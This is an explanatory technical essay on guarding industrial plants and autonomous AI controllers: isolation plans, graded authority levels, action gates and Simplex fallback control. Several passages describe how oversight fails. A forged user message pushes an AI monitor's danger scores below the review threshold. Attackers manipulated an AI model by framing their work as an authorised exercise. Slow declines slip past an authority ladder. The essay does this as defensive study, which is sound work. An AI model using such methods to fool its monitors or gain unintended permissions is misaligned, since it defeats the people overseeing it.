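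On the same day, a check on behaviour worked at a larger heat and power plant, though it protected ordinary computers rather than the turbines. The attackers had administrator rights over the company's Windows network and used its normal software distribution system to send out a program that overwrites files. Antivirus software did not recognise the program, but another security tool, which raised an alert when anything began to modify certain files, halted the overwriting on more than 100 machines.

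### What a refused command reveals

The attackers at the larger plant tried again the same day with a slightly different version, which also failed. After a system refuses a command, whoever sent it may still be on the network.

How far a refusal should lower trust depends on how often the same refusal has an innocent cause. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance on any day that an intruder is on a given path, and that an intruder causes a refusal on half the days they are present. If staff mistype a password on one day in five, a failed login raises the probability of an intruder to only about 1 in 400. Wrong authentication tags are much rarer. If faulty equipment produces one on 1 day in 1,000, a single wrong tag raises the probability to about 1 in 3.

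The origin of a failed login can also help reveal an intrusion. More than a week before the attack on the smaller plant, the attackers tried to log in to its firewall from inside the plant's network, using names such as "admin" and "user". They failed, then tried again three days later without success. They then scanned the network and, on Christmas Day, connected to three of the controllers. CERT Polska eventually traced the activity to an industrial controller with a cellular modem, which had no obvious reason to log in to a firewall. If staff had investigated the first failed logins, they would have had more than a week to find the device before the attack.

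Like a suspect sensor, an unauthorised command should lower trust in everything that shares its path or the passwords for that path. If a forged command came over the utility's radio link, the level readings on that link are suspect too, even if their residuals are small. Energy companies commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, according to CERT Polska, so one stolen password may give access to many wind farms.

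### Closing a path by degrees

Interface quarantine blocks one path and leaves the rest of the system working. The mildest form blocks writes but allows reads. Many industrial protocols mark each message as reading or writing a value, so a gateway can drop every message that would change the pump's rate while passing requests for the tank's level. Operators can still see the level, although an intruder on the path may falsify the reading. A flaw in the gateway's software could also let a write through.

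A one-way link, or data diode, prevents incoming writes more reliably because its hardware carries data in only one direction. But many protocols wait for a reply before they send more data, and a diode blocks replies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* guidance of July 2026 warns that a badly installed diode can drop these exchanges and disrupt operations. The operator therefore needs equipment on the sending side that supplies the replies.

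If blocking writes is not enough, the operator can cut all remote access, including for staff and suppliers, and finally disconnect the plant from every other network.

The operator also has to close off administrative access on each path. Polish grid companies require wind farms to communicate with them through a serial link and a narrow industrial protocol, which makes it harder to attack the grid company through a farm. But the grid companies had set no requirements for the administrative interface of the cellular router that carried this traffic. At one farm, the attackers reached that interface through a compromised firewall and used the router to enter the grid company's private cellular network.

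### The five steps of CI Fortify

The July guidance, which CISA (2026) published with the Australian directorate, the FBI and international partners, explains how to prepare for full isolation. Its example is a fictitious electricity transmission company that cuts its connections in five steps:

1. Remote workers lose access to the OT network.
2. Staff on the premises lose remote access to it too.
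3. The company cuts all connections between OT and other networks.
4. It cuts the less important connections to the OT networks of its peers.
5. It isolates its OT and vital systems completely.

The early steps reduce the intruder's opportunities while disrupting the business less. The agencies want companies to define the trigger for each step in advance and link it to their incident response plan. A water utility might take the first step when it hears of attacks on other utilities, and the third when a command to a pump arrives with a wrong authentication tag. If managers had to choose the triggers during an attack, a tank could overflow before they agreed. The agencies also insist that a graduated plan be able to end in total isolation, even if the company rarely goes that far.

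The five steps come in the same order wherever the intruder is, which is a weakness. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers arrived over the grid company's private cellular network, on which any device could connect to any other. There they found the plant's controller, which still had its default password. The plant used that controller to communicate with the grid company, and the five-step order would have left that kind of link, and so the attackers' path, open until step 4 or 5. An operator who knows which path is suspect should close it first, even if the plan closes it later.

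### Hidden dependencies, and whether the isolation holds

A plant may rely on outside services that nobody thinks of as part of it. Its computers may look up one another's addresses on a name server in the office network, or check operators' passwords against a directory there. Its control software may run on the same physical machine as the company's email. If the link to the office network is cut, operators may be unable to log in to the computer that controls the pumps, even though the pumps still work.

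Clock drift can eventually block genuine commands. Suppose commands carry a time stamp instead of a counter, and the pump rejects any that appear more than 30 seconds old. If the controller's clock runs slow by 20 parts per million relative to the pump's, which is ordinary for quartz clocks, the gap grows by 1.7 seconds a day. Without an outside time source to correct the clocks, the pump would start rejecting genuine commands after about 17 days. Certificates can also expire during a long isolation, and restoring a controller often requires licensed engineering software, which CISA advises keeping on site.

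The Australian directorate and its partners recommend periodic tests in which the operator isolates all vital systems, because testing only some may miss dependencies. A pumping station might pass when tested alone because it still gets the time from a neighbouring station, which gets it from the internet. The agencies also advise keeping a paper copy of the plan.

Once the plant is isolated, staff have to check that it stays isolated. The guidance recommends inspecting routing tables for leftover routes between the networks and regularly testing for connections from both sides. These tests can miss a path that nobody has mapped. If the smaller Polish plant had disconnected its office network, a test from the office would have found no connection, but the attackers could still have come in through the controller's cellular modem.

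An intruder who controls the network equipment can also undo the isolation. The Polish wind and solar farms often had separate virtual networks (VLANs), which use software settings to divide one set of cables and switches. But the attackers had administrator rights on the firewalls and could have changed those settings. The guidance accepts VLANs only as an interim measure and prefers physically separate equipment. It recommends strong encryption by a dedicated device for operators who must use a telephone company's lines to reach distant sites.

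Even complete isolation does not remove programs an intruder has already installed. The file-destroying program at the larger Polish plant ran without any means of communicating with its authors, so cutting the link after it had started would not have stopped it. In SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*, Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security vendor Xage Security, argues that isolation is not enough without control inside the network, because threats often get in long before anyone responds. His company has a commercial interest in that view, but the agencies partly share it. Both the Australian and the American programmes pair isolation with the ability to restore or rebuild affected systems.

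### Three months, or weeks to months

In the 2025 edition of *CI Fortify*, the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. The American aim is looser. CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation* quotes CISA's website on safe operation "for weeks to months while isolated" and reports that the agency will adapt its assessments to each sector. The joint guidance of July 2026 refers only to an extended period.

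A longer target means operators have to buy and store more. The tank's customers draw 0.02 cubic metres a second, or 1,728 cubic metres a day. If the utility adds 2 grams of chlorine to each cubic metre, it needs about 73 kilograms for three weeks and 311 for three months. Deliveries might continue, but the July guidance predicts that operators will compete for fuel, chemicals and repair staff in a crisis. A utility can check its stores against the Australian figure, while "weeks to months" could justify either amount. The American approach allows more for differences between sectors, since running alone for a month may be much harder for a power grid than for a small waterworks.

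### The case against cutting the link

The main objection to quarantine is that it can cause the disruption the attacker wanted. Operators who cut a link may be unable to monitor the plant, and neighbouring plants may be unable to coordinate with it. The July guidance acknowledges that isolation interrupts communication between systems and can affect other utilities and the organisations that dispatch electricity. If the tank's pump draws from a main that serves other stations, the tank's operators might not learn that pressure in the main is falling.

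In its zero trust guide, CISA is cautious about automatic blocking. It tells operators to "carefully scope blocking capabilities" in security software that monitors individual computers, because a block may interfere with operators' work or compromise safety-critical processes. It also warns that aggressive network isolation can cause safety incidents or shut down production. Security staff should therefore decide with the plant's operators which functions can continue in isolation and for how long. A "soft segmentation", a carefully defined boundary within the network, may be a better first step. CISA also wants plans to name the people authorised to disconnect systems and to guarantee emergency access to the equipment.

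This is less automatic than a rule that reduces permissions at once, but the two are compatible if the automatic part is narrow. On the tank, a program can safely block remote increases in the pump's rate without asking anyone, as long as staff at the site can override it. Disconnecting the whole utility affects many more people, so someone who can see the other stations should normally make that decision. The time budget limits how long they can take. In CISA's examples, the right response depends on the consequences. Shutting down may be right if an intruder has reached the safety network, while a compromised workstation that is already disconnected may not justify stopping anything.

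The objection is weaker if the plant can run without the link. CISA advises designers to make each zone of the network self-sufficient, and the July guidance calls for independent capabilities at each facility. This doesn't require an intelligent controller, since a switch at the tank could use an on-site sensor to start the pump at 2.5 metres and stop it at 4. Customers would still have water after the utility cut the link, though the utility would lose the savings from cheap night-time electricity and the ability to monitor the site from the control room.

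### What the Polish sites lost and what kept running

The attackers at the wind and solar farms cut the links themselves, so their attack was an unplanned test of this response. The grid companies could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The national transmission operator saw no effect on the stability of the power system. Analyses cited by CERT Polska found that even losing all 30 farms would not have affected stability at the time. These findings fit poorly with a minister's statement, reported in The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people.

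The farms' performance is good evidence that generation can continue without remote control, but weaker evidence that it can continue safely. In two cases the attackers disabled relays that help detect and isolate electrical faults. If the grid had needed a farm to reduce its output, the grid company could not have ordered this over the lost link. The attackers also had enough access to put generation at risk.

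At the smaller heat and power plant, the attackers reached the local controllers, and the turbine stopped. Local control therefore helps only if the intruder cannot reach it by the same path. Customers still had heat and electricity because the staff quickly reset the controllers and loaded backups of their programs. The staff began this work at about 7:30 a.m., when they still thought a contractor had made a mistake. The attackers remained active in the network until about 10:10 and could have tried to stop the controllers again while the path was open.

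## Turning doubt into a level of authority

When a residual test raises an alarm or a pump fails to carry out a command, the controller's other information may still be correct, so engineers have to decide in advance what it may continue to do. A controller's authority level is the set of actions it may carry out without fresh human approval, and a downgrade is a move to a smaller set. On the tank, a mild downgrade might cap pumping at 0.02 cubic metres a second, while a severe one would stop the autonomous controller from operating the pump at all.

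### A switch, a ladder or a permission for each action

The simplest design is a single switch that gives the controller either full authority or none. Engineers can test both positions thoroughly, and nobody has to understand an intermediate state during an attack. But one threshold has to serve every purpose. If each of the 14 false alarms a day at the tank's lower chi-square threshold shut out the autonomous controller, operators would probably choose the higher threshold or an even higher one, and larger forgeries would go undetected.

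With several levels of authority, weak evidence can trigger a small cut. An alarm at the lower threshold might limit the system's use of the pump for ten minutes, which does little harm, while repeated alarms would end its control of the pump. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) propose a similar scheme for AI that runs operations such as supply chains. A single breach of a hard threshold narrows the actions the system may take, persistent breaches switch it to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person has to authorise commitments. They recommend setting the thresholds by weighing missed detections against false alarms, delays and the workload of human reviewers.

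A controller's authority may need to shrink even if the controller has not changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent in a severe market disruption. The agent has the same model, strategy and credentials as before, but the assumptions behind its approval no longer hold. It might therefore go from trading freely to taking smaller positions, needing human approval for every trade, or only giving advice. A plant controller is in a similar situation when an intruder takes over its sensors.

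A ladder is still coarse, because each level covers many actions. Doubt about the tank's level sensor is a good reason to stop the controller from filling the tank ahead of demand, but a poor reason to stop it from reading the flow meters. The alternative is to decide on each proposed action separately, using the evidence relevant to that action. The pump's limit in the previous section, which fell as the water rose, is an example. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, distinguishes between who may act and whether a particular action may happen. An intruder with stolen credentials would pass a check on who is acting, so only a check on the action itself can stop them.

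*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists four possible decisions on a command: allow, restrict, deny or escalate. If the tank's controller requests 0.05 cubic metres a second while its level sensor is in doubt, the check can restrict the command to 0.02 and let the pump run.

People cannot make all these decisions. The tank's controller acts once a minute, so confirming every action would mean 1,440 requests a day. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) compares ways to authorise AI agents and finds that asking the user to confirm each protected action requires the most prompts. At the other extreme, permission for a whole session lets the agent continue after its circumstances have changed.

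Designers can also combine the two methods, using the level to determine which classes of action are allowed and a further check to decide on each action within them. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* lets authority rise and fall with the evidence but also sets a fixed ceiling on it. Without a ceiling, an intruder who had taken over a controller could let it operate normally for a month and so gain permissions that its owner never meant to give.

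### How a ladder can miss a slow decline

The rule that moves a system down the ladder can itself leave a gap. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a ladder of six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At each step their policy computes a readiness score,

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R,

from trust T, stability S and risk R, each between 0 and 1. Boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 separate the levels. If the score falls by more than 0.10 in one step, the policy immediately cuts authority to the level that the new score supports. To go up one level, the system needs three scores in a row that are at least 0.05 above the next boundary.

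The researchers ran the policy on 100 simulated histories, each with a 20-step period of degraded conditions. When conditions collapsed in a single step, the policy reacted in that step and, on average, left the system with more authority than the score supported for 0.8 of the 20 steps. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, the excess lasted 15.9 to 18.9 steps. Another rule, which cut authority after three scores in a row well below the current level's lower boundary, left excess authority for about 10 steps regardless of the speed of the decline.

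If a score of 0.535, which supports level 3, falls by 0.09 five times in a row, it ends at 0.085, which supports level 0. The policy still leaves the system at level 3 because no single fall exceeds 0.10.

An intruder can act slowly to avoid detection, as with the slow drift that the tank's residual test missed. A ladder of authority levels should therefore respond to a low score even if the score fell gradually. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding this trigger to the one for sudden falls, but have not tested the two together. They used invented signals and attached no actual permissions to the levels, so their figures illustrate the rule's logic rather than the performance of a working system.

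### Why a single total is not enough

Evidence about sensors, software and network security comes in different forms, and adding it up into one score lets strong evidence on one point make up for weak evidence on another. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) gives an example from a software vendor's documentation. A filter multiplies three risk probabilities by weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, adds the results, and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be an attempt to obtain credentials scores only 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38 if the other two probabilities are zero, so the filter lets it through.

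Zabolotnii's alternative is a set of hard gates. An action goes ahead only if it passes every gate, and a gate whose result is unknown counts as failed. He compared the two methods on constructed cases in which an AI coding agent proposed changes to files. Of 63 changes that should have been blocked, the sum with the vendor's settings let through 56, and the gates let through none.

This comparison overstates the gates' advantage, because a retuned sum did equally well. Zabolotnii's proof assumes that each warning signal is either on or off, and that each is the only one on in at least one case. The sum then makes the same decisions as the gates if and only if the threshold for refusal is no higher than the smallest weight. With the weights above, any single warning blocks the action at a threshold of 0.25, but none can at 0.6. A weighted sum is therefore as strict as the gates only if its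 settings prevent good evidence from offsetting bad.

Neither method can make up for a missing detector. An AI model from another vendor wrote 124 further cases without seeing the gates. Both the gates and the retuned sum let through the same 35 of the 79 violations. On the tank, if nothing checks the flow meters, no way of combining the other evidence will expose a forged flow reading.

### GATE-DT's scores, floors and vetoes

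*GATE-DT*, published in November 2026, specifies every step from evidence to permission for an online retail system, which its developers tested in an emulator rather than on a physical plant. An AI agent proposes actions such as reserving stock or taking a payment. A separate program with fixed rules gives the evidence six scores between 0 and 1 and decides whether each action may go ahead.

| Score | What it measures | Weight | Floor |
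|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality, D | Share of format and field checks passed | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Twin fidelity, F | Agreement between the digital twin and the services' own records | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Model confidence, U | The agent's stated confidence in its proposal | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| State reliability, R | Freshness and consistency of data from different places | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Security, C | Authentication, message integrity and protection against replay | 0.30 | 0.82 |
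| Provenance, P | Completeness of the evidence behind the decision | 0.15 | 0.63 |

If the program cannot verify a required piece of evidence, the affected score is zero. The program then multiplies the scores together, using the weights as exponents:

T = D^0.10 × F^0.10 × U^0.10 × R^0.25 × C^0.30 × P^0.15.

For the highest level of autonomy, T must be at least 0.80. T is a product of scores, so a single score of zero makes T zero.

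Suppose security scores 0.40 and the other five scores are 0.95. Their weights add up to 0.70, so

T = 0.95^0.70 × 0.40^0.30 ≈ 0.73,

and the program refuses the action because the total is below 0.80. If security improves to 0.80, the total rises to about 0.90, which is comfortably above the threshold. The program still refuses, because 0.80 is below the security floor of 0.82.

The floors are needed because the product, T, can stay high even when one score is low. With the other scores at 0.95, security could fall to 0.54 before T dropped below 0.80. Data quality, which has a smaller weight, could fall to 0.17. The threshold on T rules out evidence that is mediocre throughout. If all six scores were exactly at their floors, each would pass individually, but T would be only 0.70.

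Some violations lead to refusal regardless of the scores. These hard vetoes include invalid authentication, a replayed event, conflicting versions of the stock record, and a payment whose outcome is unknown. Data more than half a second old can also trigger one.

An action needs a sufficient total, six scores at or above their floors, no veto, and a high enough autonomy level. At A3 the agent may act within the policy for each type of action. At A2 it may take only low-risk actions that people have approved in advance, at A1 it may only advise, and at A0 all autonomous action stops. A critical security violation can lower the level straight to A0.

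GATE-DT uses weights and thresholds that were chosen by hand rather than calibrated on data, and small details, such as how many checks apply, can change the outcome. The security score is the share of applicable checks that an action passes. If five checks apply and one fails, the score is 0.80 and the program rejects the action. If six apply and one fails, the score is 0.83, which meets the minimum, and only a veto would stop the action.

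### What the gating achieved in the emulator

The developers compared GATE-DT with the same AI agent working under ordinary security controls. The hardest scenario combined delayed data, equipment failures, replay attacks, fraudulent requests and a surge in demand. Over 20 trials of it, the share of executed autonomous actions that broke a consistency, security or transaction rule fell from 8.8% to 1.9% with GATE-DT, and the share of fraudulent requests that got through fell from 5.3% to 1.4%.

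With GATE-DT, 4.1% of legitimate actions were held up, compared with 0.9% without it, and completed orders fell from 96.1% to 94.2%. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 reduced rule-breaking actions to 0.9%, but increased the share of legitimate actions held up to 11.2%.

The program enforced a downgrade within 24 to 61 milliseconds of detecting a violation, though returning to A3 after a disruption took one to two minutes. On a physical plant, detection is likely to take far longer than the downgrade itself. The tank sends one reading a minute, so even a perfect residual test could take a minute to detect a forgery.

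The developers also tested the design with parts removed one at a time. Without the gate that enforces permissions and vetoes, 8.4% of executed actions broke a rule, almost as many as with no gating at all. Keeping the agent permanently at A3 raised the figure only from 1.9% to 2.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking individual actions, and the ladder added little to those checks. A ladder may matter more in a plant, where a controller's actions can be harder to check one by one.

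These results come from one emulator, six scenarios and one set of weights. GATE-DT also included safeguards for database transactions that the comparison system lacked, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the gating alone. The results still support the general approach, but a plant operator could not reuse the numbers, because a stock record in a busy shop is too old after half a second, while a minute-old level reading is normal for the tank.

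### Why the decision belongs outside the controller

An autonomous controller is poorly suited to judge how much authority it should have, because it relies on the data in doubt. A controller that receives a false reading may still be very confident in its plan. In GATE-DT, ignoring the agent's stated confidence changed the rate of rule-breaking actions by only 0.1 percentage points.

An attacker can also manipulate a controller based on a language model by giving it a false account of its task. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, described how attackers linked to a state used an AI model against roughly thirty organisations by presenting the work as an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli concludes that a mechanism outside the model should enforce permission at the point of action, preferably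 with a hardware element that the AI system does not control. He would keep the model's internal safeguards as a first layer. The article reports no test of this design.

Moving the decision to a second AI model may not solve the problem. Zabolotnii cites an experiment in which an AI monitor gave each proposed action a danger score out of 10, and any action scoring 3 or more had to wait for a person. A forged message that appeared to come from the user lowered the average score of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3. The monitor was separate from the agent, but it read the same text. Dai and colleagues write that in hospitals, too, a second model often shares the first one's data and blind spots.

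The mechanism that decides the controller's level of authority therefore needs its own evidence as well as its own software. On the tank, it could be a small program that runs on separate hardware beside the pump and reads the pump's own float switch. The autonomous controller could send it requests but could not change its rules.

Learned models can still contribute, since they may detect patterns that fixed rules miss. Zabolotnii lets a model's low confidence reduce autonomy but still requires every other check when its confidence is high. An attacker who deceives the model could therefore cause an unnecessary downgrade but not gain a new permission.

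Attackers can also target an outside mechanism. GATE-DT's guarantees assume that nobody has compromised the program that grants permission, and its evaluation does not cover a complete failure of that program. Keeping the mechanism small makes it easier to inspect and protect.

### Actions that can and cannot be undone

The evidence an action needs depends on what happens if that evidence is false. Let p be the probability that it is false, b the benefit of acting if it is true, and l the loss from acting if it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average if

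(1 − p) × b > p × l, or p < b / (b + l).

If a mistake does about as much harm as a success does good, the controller can act whenever the evidence is more likely true than false. If a mistake does a thousand times as much harm, the chance that the evidence is false must be below about 0.1%. Irreversible actions tend to need this stricter limit. An example is adding far too much chlorine to the tank, which can't be undone once the water reaches customers' taps. Running the pump too fast for a minute is reversible, because customers soon draw off the extra water.

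Reversibility also depends on the state of the plant. With the water at 3 metres, a minute of full pumping adds 0.18 metres, which normal demand removes within a minute and a half of the pump stopping. At 4.9 metres, the same command makes the tank overflow after 33 seconds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that, in general, the command alone is not enough to judge whether it is acceptable. If the level reading is in doubt and there is no independent reading, the deciding mechanism should assume that full pumping is irreversible.

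Oktenli would also tie a system's authority to the stakes of each action. A military system might gather sensor data or reposition itself freely, but would need a person's explicit approval for a strike that risks irreversible harm. If approval does not arrive in time, the system aborts. Zabolotnii likewise treats a missed review as a reason to wait or stop, and never as consent.

Defaulting to inaction suits a weapon or an online payment better than it suits many plants. If the tank's pump stops, normal demand empties the tank in 25 minutes. A robot that is balancing or holding a heavy load can cause harm if it stops. Engineers must therefore choose a default for each plant. For the tank, it might be pumping at a steady 0.02 cubic metres a second.

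Oktenli points out that a sequence of small steps can do serious damage even when each step is harmless. Suppose the tank's controller may raise the pump's rate by up to 0.005 cubic metres a second without approval. Six increases of that size would take the pump from normal demand to full pumping. A permission should therefore limit the cumulative effect of the steps as well as each step.

### Airbus's three flight-control laws

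Airbus built a ladder of authority into its airliners long before anyone proposed one for AI agents. Pilots of an A330 move a sidestick, and computers translate its movements into positions of the control surfaces. The rules for this translation are called control laws:

- **Normal law** gives the computers the most authority. They limit pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots cannot stall the aircraft even by holding the stick fully back.
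- **Alternate law** keeps some of these protections but drops the one against stalling. Pilots get a stall warning instead.
- **Direct law** removes the protections, and the stick commands the positions of the control surfaces directly.

A control system can reduce its authority when its sensors disagree, without identifying why the measurements are wrong. The A330's flight-control computers normally use the median of three airspeed measurements. If one deviates too far from the other two, the computers reject it and use the average of the remaining pair. If those two also disagree too much, the computers reject both and switch to a form of alternate law. A fall of more than 30 knots in one second in the airspeed they are using has the same effect.

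In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on Air France flight 447. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the French investigators' final report, writes that the system reacted as designed. It rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and reverted to a lower control law. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Cutting the automation's authority at the right moment is therefore not enough if the crew cannot take over successfully.

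Comparing sensors also fails when the faulty ones agree. EASA (2012), the European aviation regulator, warned that two or three angle-of-attack sensors blocked at the same angle could activate stall protection when there was no danger of a stall. The computers would then push the nose down, and the pilots might be unable to stop them even with the stick fully back. A later directive, EASA (2015), describes an A321 whose stall protection activated after two of these sensors became blocked during a climb. The crew regained control and landed safely. The US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* attributes the blockage to freezing water and notes that the aircraft pitched down as designed.

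AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) reported an interim remedy in which crews were to downgrade the flight controls by hand, leaving one of the three air data units on and switching off the other two. This puts the aircraft into alternate law, which removes the protection that is pushing the nose down. The automatic rule could not do this because it depends on the sensors giving different readings, and the blocked sensors gave matching ones.

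### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX more authority than its sensor data justified. MCAS automatically moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down at high angles of attack, so that the aircraft handles as regulations require. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but erroneous data from one was enough to activate MCAS.

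A review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), describes how MCAS commands could accumulate. Each command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. If the pilots countered with the electric trim switches while the false reading continued, MCAS reset and issued another command five seconds after they released the switches. It moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount each time, regardless of how far the stabiliser had already moved. After several commands, the crew could no longer compensate with the control column alone. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

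The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing derived this limit from the sensors' tolerances and the normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage, so it has a physical basis that GATE-DT's thresholds lack. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required the new software and a test of the sensors.

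Boeing also reduced MCAS's authority even when the sensors agree. It can activate only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and it must stop while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. The two flight-control computers now monitor each other's stabiliser commands and can shut down erroneous ones.

The changes address faults rather than tampering, but the limit on the stabiliser's movement would help against both. An intruder who forged both angle-of-attack readings would pass the comparison, and could trigger MCAS repeatedly by faking a return to a low angle and then another high one. The limit would still leave the pilots enough control to fly the aircraft, because it depends on the stabiliser's position instead of the angle of attack.

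## Handing control to a simpler, verified controller

After a downgrade, something still has to run the plant. An airliner's crew can take over, but many plants have nobody at the controls, and a person may not respond in time. Engineers can instead provide a simple, predictable fallback controller that they have verified in advance. Runtime assurance means monitoring a controller in operation and overriding it before it makes the plant unsafe.

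The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It continually predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and takes over when that path would come too close to the ground, whatever the cause of the dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

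### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, applies this idea to automatic controllers. It has three components:

- An advanced controller normally runs the plant. It performs well but is too complex to verify.
- A fallback controller keeps computing its own command, so that it is always ready to take over.
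- A decision module receives both commands and the state of the plant, and passes on one of the commands.

In each control cycle, the decision module predicts where the advanced controller's command would take the plant. If the fallback could still keep the plant safe from there, the module passes the command on. Otherwise, it sends the fallback's command.

Engineers have to verify only the fallback and the decision module. They can retrain or replace the advanced controller without repeating the verification, because the safety argument does not depend on how that controller behaves.

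Some designs return control to the advanced controller as soon as the plant is back in a safe state. In latched designs, the fallback controller stays in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval. A latched design is needed when tampering is suspected, because the plant can return to a safe state, such as a safe water level, while the intruder still has access.

### Why safety follows from switching in time

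A plant can be undamaged and already beyond saving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, but no braking can stop it in time. The definition of safety therefore needs two sets of states. The allowed set, A, contains every state in which no harm has happened yet. The safe set, S, is a part of A that the plant never leaves once the fallback is in control:

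if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ t₀,

where x is the state of the plant and t₀ is the time at which the fallback takes over.

For a car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and brakes that slow it at a rate a, the safe set consists of the states in which

d ≥ v² / 2a.

At 20 metres a second, the car needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres a second squared. Each metre it travels while braking reduces both sides of the inequality by one metre, so the inequality still holds when the car stops.

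Suppose the plant is in S at the start of a control cycle. The decision module passes on the advanced controller's command only after checking that the next state is also in S. If it rejects the command, the fallback keeps the plant in S. Then the same holds for the next cycle, so the plant never leaves S, whatever the advanced controller does, even if an attacker has taken it over.

This proof requires that the decision module know the true state of the plant, that its model predict the next state accurately enough, and that the fallback's commands reach the equipment. Engineers can handle ordinary errors by shrinking S by a margin that covers them, but an intruder may be able to break any of the three conditions by much more than that margin.

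### The time budget on the tank

A pump takes time to stop. Detection, decision and shutdown must all fit within the time budget, which is the time left before the plant becomes unsafe.

Suppose the tank's pump is running at full rate while customers draw the usual amount, so the level rises by 0.18 metres a minute. Detection takes a minute because readings arrive once a minute. The decision takes another minute, while the module waits for a second reading to confirm the first. The pump takes a third minute to stop, and a cautious engineer assumes full flow until it has. The tank overflows at 5 metres, so the response must start when the level is no higher than

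5 − 0.18 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 4.46 metres.

From 3 metres, the water reaches the 4.46-metre limit after about 8 minutes of full pumping. If customers stop drawing water, the level rises by 0.30 metres a minute and the limit drops to 4.10 metres. A utility that wants protection at any level of demand has to use the lower limit, which leaves another 36 centimetres of the tank unused. Acting on a single reading would start the fallback a minute sooner and raise the limits to 4.64 and 4.40 metres, but noise would then trigger it more often.

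*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) derives a general form of this rule. If an attacker may control the plant for a time η, the plant must start with a margin c that no command can use up faster than c/η. For repeated attacks, the paper also requires the plant to regain the whole margin before the next one. With the pump off, customers lower the tank's level by 0.12 metres a minute, so regaining 0.54 metres takes 4.5 minutes. If the intruder retakes control of the pump sooner, the next response has less than three minutes.

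Auto GCAS has much less time to act. Its designers wanted it to act only after an alert pilot would have pulled up, because pilots would switch off a system that interfered too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an intervention would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid a crash.

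### Checking the fallback during operation

Proving in advance that a fallback is safe can be difficult, especially for plants with nonlinear behaviour. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof with checks during operation. Their decision module always stores a plan, which is a list of commands that would keep the plant safe indefinitely. In each cycle:

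1. The advanced controller proposes the next command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a safe condition.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module keeps the stored plan.
4. The module carries out the first command of the plan it now holds and removes it from the list.

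When the water is at 4.60 metres, the tank's advanced controller might propose a minute of full pumping. The fallback adds a command to stop. The pump takes another minute to stop, so the simulated level peaks at 4.96 metres, and the module accepts the plan. A minute later the water is at 4.78 metres, and the advanced controller proposes another minute of full pumping. Under the new plan the level would peak at 5.14 metres, so the module rejects it and carries out the stored plan's next command, which is to stop.

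The module is provably safe because it starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, and the rest of the plan is still safe after each command. Neither controller has to be correct for this to hold, but a poor fallback will make the module reject many harmless commands.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex in simulations of F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. Their fallback used neural networks developed for encounters between two aircraft. When these networks alone controlled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. In another simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle without colliding, and the module rejected ten of the proposed plans.

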